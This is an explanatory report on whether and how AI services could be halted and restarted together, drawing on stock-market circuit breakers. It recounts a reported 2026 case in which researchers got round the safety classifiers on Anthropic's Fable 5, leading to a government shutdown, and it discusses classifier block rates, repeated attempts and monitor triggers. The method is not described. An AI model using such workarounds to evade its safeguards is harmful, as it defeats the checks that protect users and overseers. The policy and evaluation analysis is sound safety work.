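Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5, the version for cybersecurity teams, had fewer safeguards.

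On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told American officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. Amazon was an odd source for the complaint because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models.

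Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not describe the threat. The formal order followed late that afternoon and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

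The two sides disagree about most of what happened before the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of recklessness, and an official familiar with the calls says the company claimed that Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denies that there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The sources are all anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The dispute bears on whether the order was avoidable, because a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

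They also disagree about the danger. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which Anthropic disputed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

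### What allowed the restart

The government's first condition for a restart was outside Anthropic's control, however well the company repaired its safeguards. On 12 June an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps in the next few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Daily talks followed, and the service returned in stages.

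| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed American institutions and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stays barred. |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services. The cloud companies follow later, and some Mythos 5 partners are still waiting. |

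The best technical evidence for reopening Fable 5 was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Its assessment covered both the old and new safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the decision to reopen.

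The classifier can't explain why Mythos 5 came back first either, because Anthropic built it for Fable 5. For Mythos 5, Lutnick relied on limiting who could use the model. Axios said it wasn't clear how Anthropic had answered the original concerns. When the department withdrew the remaining controls, Lutnick cited its evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion usually means something reaches people who aren't supposed to have it.

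Anthropic repaired the safeguard while disputing that it had needed an emergency repair. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker has to get through a wide margin before reaching anything dangerous. The company maintains that Amazon's technique only got into this margin. The repair has made Fable 5 somewhat less useful, because the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding. (Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.)

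A 99% success rate can also fail to stop someone who keeps trying. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might attract attention. Still, a restart test should measure what an attacker can do with many attempts as well as with one.

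The government also obtained promises that had little to do with the fault. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials early access to some future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. These may be good ideas, but early access to future models doesn't affect whether the current ones are safe to restart.

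A company that loses money every day it is closed is in a poor position to refuse such requests. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this gave it another reason to reach an agreement. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to. Perez praises the service's return as a structured reopening of a kind that AI law almost entirely neglects. It was orderly by the end, but the two sides worked out the conditions while the service was down, whereas exchanges publish their conditions in advance.

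### A fixed end time or a safety condition

Exchanges can set the length of a halt in advance because traders need roughly the same time to assess the situation on any bad day. The time needed to repair AI systems varies much more. A fixed end time would let customers plan and prevent anyone from keeping a provider closed indefinitely, but the fault might still be there when the time ran out. A provider that knew its service was still dangerous would have to reopen anyway or stay closed and lose customers to its rivals, which would penalize the most careful company.

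A safety condition avoids this if providers can meet it. A condition that names a test and a passing mark would be better than one that requires safeguards no one can get around, because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help to set the mark. It would score each way round a model's safeguards on four points:

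- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The scale has a flaw as a restart test for a joint halt, because its first point compares a model with existing tools, which include other AI models. If five providers' models all had the same dangerous ability, each could score low on that point because the other four had it too. Testers would need to compare each model only with the tools that remained available during the halt.

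A scheme could also combine the two approaches by ending the halt at a fixed time unless testers showed that the fault remained. Any extension would cover every provider that still had the fault. Providers without it would reopen, however, and the others would again lose customers to them.

### All together or each when cleared

Reopening all providers together protects the slowest one but harms every provider's customers. Suppose five providers begin repairs together, and each is equally likely to finish at any point in the next 10 days. On average, a provider will need 5 days, but the slowest of the five will need 8.3, because the expected time for the slowest of *n* providers is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the whole period. One badly run company could keep the whole industry closed, and might not mind doing so if its rivals were losing more than it was.

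Letting each provider reopen when cleared restores service sooner and rewards quick repairs, including careless ones. It also means that a provider that stops can again lose customers to rivals that reopen first. In the earlier example, a provider was better off joining a 14-day halt because it expected to lose 1,400 by joining and 2,000 by carrying on. Suppose it now expects to be cleared four days after its rivals. It would lose another 400 in revenue and, if customers leave at a steady rate, about 290 in future business. Joining would then cost about 2,090, so it would rather carry on. If no customers left, the cost would be 1,800 and it would still be better off joining.

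After a market-wide halt, each share reopens when its own auction is ready, so one company's shares may start trading several minutes before another's. But the venues that compete to trade the same share generally restart it together. The 2012 rules allowed other venues to resume after 15 minutes even if the main listing exchange hadn't. Most, if not all, have since adopted rules that make them wait for price bands, which in practice means waiting for the listing exchange.

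AI providers could similarly restart one function at a time, perhaps beginning with ordinary answers and leaving agents' tools until last. All the providers would restart a given function on the same day, so none would gain a head start. A slow repair to one company's agent tools would then delay everyone's agents but wouldn't stop a hospital from using any of the models to summarise its records.

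Alternatively, cleared providers could return early but serve only their existing customers for a week or two. This would reduce switching, although a business with accounts at two providers could still move its work between them. It would also be an agreement among rivals not to compete for customers, so it would carry considerable antitrust risk unless a law authorized it.

### Who checks the repair

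A provider knows its own system best but loses money until it passes the check. Rivals have the skill to test the system and could profit from failing it. A government laboratory has less commercial interest, but the officials it reports to may want something else from the provider, as the June negotiations showed. Independent testers would avoid some of these conflicts if all the providers paid into a common fund and none could choose its own tester.

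Even an honest checker could put some providers at a competitive disadvantage by testing them one at a time. With five providers and two days for each, the first would reopen on day 2 and the last on day 10. In the worked example, those eight days would cost the last provider about 570 in lost customers, on top of the lost revenue, so providers would have reason to lobby for an early place in the queue. Several teams could test in parallel to shorten the gap. If there weren't enough testers, the checker could hold back every result until all five were ready, but then the first provider would stay closed for eight days after its own check was finished.

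The stock market relies on a checker with a commercial interest, since the main listing exchange competes with the venues that have to wait for it. This works partly because the decision leaves little room for judgement. The auction price is either within the limits or outside them, and other firms know the rules. A published AI test with a clear passing mark would likewise make the choice of checker less important and give providers less reason to fight over it, provided that the test measured the right danger.

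## Checking whether halts calm a crisis or worsen it

A halt can start on time, reach every exchange and end with an orderly reopening, and still leave the market worse off than if trading had continued. Economists have argued about whether halts help or harm since the first American rule in 1988. They have clear theories of how a halt could do either, but few market-wide halts to study to find out which effect is larger.

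### How a pause can bring buyers back

The Brady panel hoped that a pause would give buyers time to notice low prices. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) offered a reason buyers might stay away without a pause. Traders can send a market order, which accepts whatever price is available when it arrives, or a limit order, which sets the worst price they will accept. Either way, they must commit before seeing what everyone else is doing.

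Suppose a share last traded at $90 and an investor thinks it is worth $92. On a quiet day she can buy at about $90 and expect to gain $2. During heavy selling, her order might go through at $84 or at $96. The average is still $90, but she now risks losing $4, so she may not buy. A limit order at $92 would keep her from paying more, but it might go through only because sellers had learned something bad about the company. Each buyer who stays away leaves fewer buyers for the next seller, and the price drops further.

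During a pause, traders can see how many buy and sell orders are waiting. This gives them a clearer idea of the price they are likely to get, which makes buying less risky. Greenwald and Stein claim only that a well-designed halt may help in this way when the surge in trading is very large.

A halt might also stop a run. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, point out that investors can sell shares because others are selling, just as depositors may withdraw money from a sound bank because others are withdrawing theirs. But a halt also prevents people who urgently need cash from selling. In an earlier paper, Draus (now De Luca) and Van Achter concluded that halts are most useful when few traders are likely to have such a need. That summary comes from Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the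 European Union's markets regulator, ESMA.

### How an expected halt can speed up the fall

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) describes how traders may also change their behaviour before a halt if they can see one coming. Someone with 100,000 shares to sell would normally spread the sales over the day, because one large sale pushes the price down. If trading may stop at noon, the seller must choose between accepting a worse price now and perhaps not selling until tomorrow. Many will sell now. The magnet effect arises because these sales push the price towards the threshold, which gives the remaining sellers more reason to hurry.

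Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders who expect the halt move some of their business to the smaller market beforehand. Prices on the main market then swing less, but trading there becomes harder. The smaller market becomes busier and more volatile. A joint halt can therefore shift business between venues even if it applies to all of them.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that a halt can also lower prices through investors who have borrowed to buy shares. In the paper's model, which has two investors and one stock, the more optimistic investor normally borrows to buy more of the stock.

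To put rough, invented numbers on this, suppose the optimist thinks the stock is worth $110, the pessimist thinks it is worth $90, and the optimist owns 80% of the wealth. Without a halt, the price is roughly the average of their views weighted by wealth, or $106. Now suppose trading is about to close:

1. The optimist can't safely keep borrowed money in the stock, because he couldn't sell if bad news arrived and might be unable to repay.
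2. He sells shares until he owes nothing.
3. Somebody has to own those shares, so the price falls until the pessimist is willing to buy them, at about $90.
4. Both investors can foresee this, so the optimist starts selling before the threshold is close, which lowers the price earlier and makes it swing more.

The closure has cut the price by $16, even though neither investor's beliefs have changed. If each had owned half the wealth, the price would have started at $100 and fallen by only $10. The price therefore falls more when pessimists own little of the market, which surprised Chen and colleagues.

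In the model, a tight threshold reduces the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps rarer, mostly because trading stops before they can develop. But medium-sized gaps become more common, and prices can fluctuate more during the day. A regulator who looked only at the size of the day's fall might conclude that a halt had calmed the market when it had made prices more volatile.

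The model leaves out the confusion that Greenwald and Stein described, so it shows the costs of a halt without most of the benefits. Because its market stays shut until the end of the day, it is a better guide to the American 20% rule than to a 15-minute pause. In the published version, also called *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) concluded that a halt could leave investors better or worse off overall.

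Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a test of the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. A market near its threshold has usually had terrible news, which could explain much of this. But bad news alone less easily explains why volatility rose faster close to the threshold.

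A different trigger might weaken the magnet effect. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is smaller when the modeled trigger is based on volatility rather than the price level. Exchanges could also make the timing of halts partly random. Hui Chen, lead author on the *Dark Side* papers, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large fall may simply mean investors have learned something.

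### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a year of extreme falls in share prices. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of major companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in only seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed half an hour after opening, which left about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The CSI 300 rose 2% the next day.

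The two thresholds were probably too close together. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, another fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to sell at once. In the United States, the first halt and the early close are now 13 percentage points apart. The American thresholds were closer together in October 1997, which may have caused a similar rush to sell. Chen also thinks 5% was too tight for a market as volatile as China's, where ordinary news can move prices that far.

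Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They concluded that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news, and contributed to volatility and speculation. They also found that unequal information and a shortage of willing buyers or sellers influenced the magnet effect near the thresholds. Individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so a market of large institutions might react differently.

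A market-wide rule can also link shares that have little to do with each other. Guillaumie and colleagues cite Liu and Zeng (2019), who showed that a fall in one company's shares brings the whole market closer to a halt, which gives investors a reason to sell other shares. A rule for halting AI services together could have the same effect if trouble at one provider made customers of all the others expect a shutdown.

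China's experience is the strongest real-world warning about badly chosen thresholds. But we can't tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because nobody knows how prices would have moved on those two days without it.

### Why a calm market after a halt proves little

Trading halts happen at the worst moments of a crisis, which usually pass on their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that volatility reaches 50 during a panic and would halve every 10 minutes with or without a halt. If trading stops for 15 minutes, volatility will be about 18 when it resumes. A researcher who compared the two figures would wrongly credit the halt with a 65% reduction in volatility.

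To measure the effect, the researcher needs a similar market that kept trading. If volatility there also fell to 18, the halt had no effect. If it fell only to 30, the halt may have caused the other 12 points of the drop. A market-wide halt makes this comparison hard because it stops trading in all the shares that could have been used for it.

### The American halts of March 2020

During the four halts of March 2020, investors were trying to work out what a pandemic would do to the economy. The S&P 500 fell further after each halt.

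| Date | When the halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% down | 7.6% down |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% down | 9.5% down |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% down | 12.0% down |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% down | 5.2% down |

The market can fall further even after a halt that works, since a pause isn't meant to cancel bad news. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Some of its data suggest that buyers came back. The opening and reopening auctions together traded about as many shares as the opening auctions had on ordinary days in January. On three of the four days, more of the single-share pauses after the reopening followed sharp rises than sharp falls.

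Its evidence on volatility is weaker. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and they compared the four days with January 2020 and with other turbulent days that spring. The index had not fallen 7% on any of those other days, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without a halt.

The report's analysis and conclusions also describe the result differently. According to the analysis, volatility after the halts settled near the level of the other turbulent days, and only exchange-traded funds came close to the calmer level of January. According to the conclusions, volatility in general settled near the January level. The more modest description in the analysis matches the detailed account of the data.

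The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and had no data to judge the 20% level. It reasoned that prices had kept falling past 7% and then stopped short of 13%, so neither threshold seemed to be drawing prices toward it. This is some evidence against a strong pull, since prices that had fallen only because of a rush to sell should have bounced back. But it is weak evidence about how traders behaved before the halt. On three of the days, the index crossed 7% within six minutes of the opening, after a night of heavy selling, which left almost no trading before the halt to study. On 18 March the fall took about two hours, and just before the halt, the orders waiting at the best prices were about as large as in January for most kinds of shares, which suggests traders were not rushing to sell.

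The exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, reached similar conclusions. According to its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, returns steadied after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders also tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. The researchers compared companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. This comparison helps show whether index membership matters, but it can't isolate the effect of the halt because trading stopped in both groups. But the research also found that firms that normally supply buy and sell orders were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in one share.

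The study *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over a comparable period. It found that the halts raised volatility immediately after trading resumed. They also widened the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market.

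The exchanges may still be right that volatility fell later in the day, but the extra volatility at the reopening suggests that any benefit took time to appear. Even a careful comparison needs shares or days that would have behaved like those in the halt, and few days resemble those of March 2020.

Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices approached the threshold, and that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts."

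More recent halts abroad could provide better evidence. South Korea had eleven in 2026, almost three times as many as America had in March 2020, so researchers could check whether traders behaved differently by the eleventh. The high number also suggests that Seoul's 8% threshold was fairly low for that year.

### When prices are moving for a good reason

A halt is more likely to help when confusion or panic has pushed prices away from what companies are worth. When prices are responding to real news, they need to move, and a halt only delays the change. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied automatic halts in E-mini futures that began immediately after the release of economic data. They found that prices then strayed from the level the news justified, mostly by overshooting it.

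A halt might also reduce early losses without changing where prices end up. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993), in *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, studied a small stock market during the October 1987 crash. They found that halts reduced the initial loss and the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the next day's opening, but made no difference in the long run.

### Evidence from pauses in single shares

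Halts in single shares are common enough to study in bulk. Guillaumie and colleagues followed 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments on European exchanges from April to December 2016 and counted 8,896 halts. Their main analysis used 4,250 of these, leaving out halts near the start or end of the trading day and halts within ten minutes of another in the same instrument, because those would have distorted the comparison.

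They then compared trading before and after each halt. The table gives the average changes for shares in basis points (hundredths of a percent of the price).

| Period compared on each side of the halt | Volatility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | No clear change | 3.4 wider |
| 5 minutes | 0.4 lower | 1.8 wider |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 lower | 0.8 wider |

Prices were calmer over ten minutes, but spreads widened, which made trading cost more, especially at first. On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, both measures improved over ten minutes, with volatility falling by about 16 basis points and spreads narrowing by 33. Halts may work better in a real crisis, but the shock of the result would also have worn off as the day went on. The study has no control group for these figures, so it can't separate the two explanations.

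By one estimate, auctions that end a halt settled about 34% of the uncertainty about the new price, compared with 12% for auctions that exchanges hold at midday on a fixed schedule. This comparison addresses a narrower question than whether halts calm a crisis, but it supports Greenwald and Stein's argument that traders learn something useful during a pause.

European exchanges don't generally coordinate their halts, so a share can keep trading elsewhere when its main exchange stops. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the other exchanges dropped sharply during these halts because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. American regulators had suspected something different in 2010, when other venues kept trading while the NYSE slowed down.

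If investors voluntarily stop trading elsewhere when one venue halts, a rule that binds every venue adds less than it seems to. But such restraint would probably be rare among AI customers, because someone who wants a contract summarised doesn't need to wait for the largest provider to return before using another.

The same researchers review earlier work on the magnet effect and find mixed results. In Taiwan, prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, with only weak signs of this near the lower one. In India, trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper. The most convincing test they describe is by Brogaard and Roshak (2016), who compared American shares while the SEC was introducing single-share halts in stages, so that some had the rule and others didn't. They found no magnet effect. Well-informed traders held back some of their trading because a halt would have prevented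 them from using what they knew, and extreme price moves became rarer and smaller.

### A laboratory test

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman recruited 72 people, nearly all master's students, and put them into nine markets of eight traders. The participants traded certificates that paid an uncertain dividend, in periods of up to three minutes, and earned about $30 each on average.

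Three markets had no halts. In three others, a large price move could stop trading for 30 seconds, and in the last three it could close the market for the rest of the period. When a price moved between 5% and 10% from its reference level, an experimenter drew a card to decide whether to halt trading, with a 50% chance of a halt. For larger moves the chance was 90%.

| Rule | Average time open, out of 180 seconds | Trades per second while open |
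|---|---|---|
| No halt | 180 | 0.0308 |
| 30-second halt | 160 | 0.0312 |
| Closure for the period | 88 | 0.0427 |

The threat of closure sped up trading by more than a third, while the threat of a short halt made almost no difference. The conclusion held when the researchers counted only the trades made before the first interruption. They checked this because trading might have been busiest early in each period, which would make markets that shut early look faster.

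The traders' explanations match the numbers. One who faced closure "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". Several who faced short halts said the pause gave them time to think, and none said it had made them trade sooner.

Neither rule had a clear effect on prices. Although traders rushed, prices were on average no further from the certificates' expected value than in markets without halts. But borrowed money drives the fall in Chen's model, and these traders had none at stake. Students playing for $30 may also stay calmer than a fund manager with a billion dollars at risk.

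The experiment and China's experience together suggest that the length of a halt matters a good deal. People hurry to trade much more when they fear being shut out for a long time than when they know trading will soon resume.

### What may carry over to AI

Any lesson for a joint halt of AI services is an inference from how traders behave. Three possible side effects seem worth taking seriously.

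**Users may rush their work.** A company that expects to lose its AI service this afternoon has good reason to run tomorrow's jobs this morning, and an attacker would hurry too. The company may also skip checks, for example by letting an agent change a database before anyone has reviewed the plan.

A rush becomes a magnet effect only if it raises the number that triggers the halt. Suppose a halt begins when monitors flag 10,000 requests as suspicious in an hour. Providers receive 8 million requests an hour, all harmless, and the monitors wrongly flag 0.1% of them, or 8,000. If a rumour of a halt leads customers to send 30% more requests, the monitors will flag 10,400 and trigger the halt. If the threshold were a percentage of all requests, the rush would not trigger a halt, because the flagged share would stay at 0.1%. A confirmed flaw in shared software is an even safer trigger, because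 extra requests cannot create one.

The length of the halt probably also matters. If an AI halt lasts until a repair is finished, customers can't know when service will return, which makes it more like the closure in the experiment than like the 30-second pause. A short first stage with a guaranteed end should cause less of a rush, although providers might have to extend it. Customers who fear a long halt could also move to providers outside the scheme before it begins, much as Subrahmanyam's traders change markets early.

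**Companies may hide incidents near the threshold.** A fall in the S&P 500 is public, but an AI provider may be the only one that knows about an incident. In the earlier example, each provider loses 1,400 in a 14-day halt. Suppose five serious incidents reported in a week would start one. Companies may lose little by filing the first four reports. The company that files the fifth loses 1,400 and imposes the same loss on its rivals, so its staff may decide that the incident wasn't very serious or that the report can wait until Monday.

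The count would then slow as it neared the threshold instead of speeding up, and the halt might never begin. Triggers would be less vulnerable to this if they relied on evidence from victims or independent monitors, or if companies that reported promptly paid a smaller penalty, or none, for the incident itself.

False alarms may weaken compliance. Staff who have seen many needless halts may hesitate over the next one. Customers will arrange backups with providers outside the scheme, and the more of them do so, the less AI use the next halt will stop.

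We can't learn much about this from stock exchanges, because they have to obey the rule and most of them stop automatically. Repetition can help, though. Shares reopened fastest after the last of the four halts in March 2020, and the Working Group thought practice was one of the reasons. Frequent drills might give providers the same practice without leading customers to think that real alarms are usually false, as long as everyone can tell a drill from a real alarm.

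### What a drill or trial could measure

Researchers could repeat the laboratory experiment with AI users. Paid volunteers would do the same office tasks with an AI agent. One group would know that the service might close for the rest of the session, another that it might pause for five minutes, and a third that it would stay on. The researchers could then compare how quickly each group sent requests, how often people skipped a check and how many mistakes reached the finished work.

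A live trial could copy the staged introduction of single-share halts. Providers might apply the rule to one function first, in some countries chosen at random, and add the others over several months. Meanwhile, they could compare countries with and without the rule during the same week, to avoid crediting the halt with ending a crisis that was already fading. They should measure how many customers switched providers before and during each halt.

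Hidden incidents would distort the weekly counts. If serious incidents were independent and averaged three a week, about 17 weeks in 100 would have exactly four and about 18 would have five or more. A record showing 30 weeks in 100 with exactly four incidents and only 5 weeks with more would suggest that companies were holding reports back. Real incidents often cluster, so investigators would have to check the companies' internal records before accusing anyone.

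A drill without an attack can measure only the harm a halt does. To measure the benefit, testers could release simulated attackers into a closed copy of a company's network and halt the service in half of the runs, chosen at random. They should record the damage both when the halt ends and several days later, because a pause may only delay an attacker, just as the halts of 1987 reduced the first loss without changing the eventual one.

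Chen and colleagues' model is also a reason to be cautious about testing monitors silently for a year before connecting them to a real halt. They warn that prices from a period without a circuit breaker will understate how often one would trigger, because traders had no reason to rush to trade before a halt. A silent AI trial has the same weakness, because behavior may change once an alarm can stop the service. Users may rush to use the service before a halt, causing more alarms than the trial predicted, or companies may stop reporting, causing fewer.
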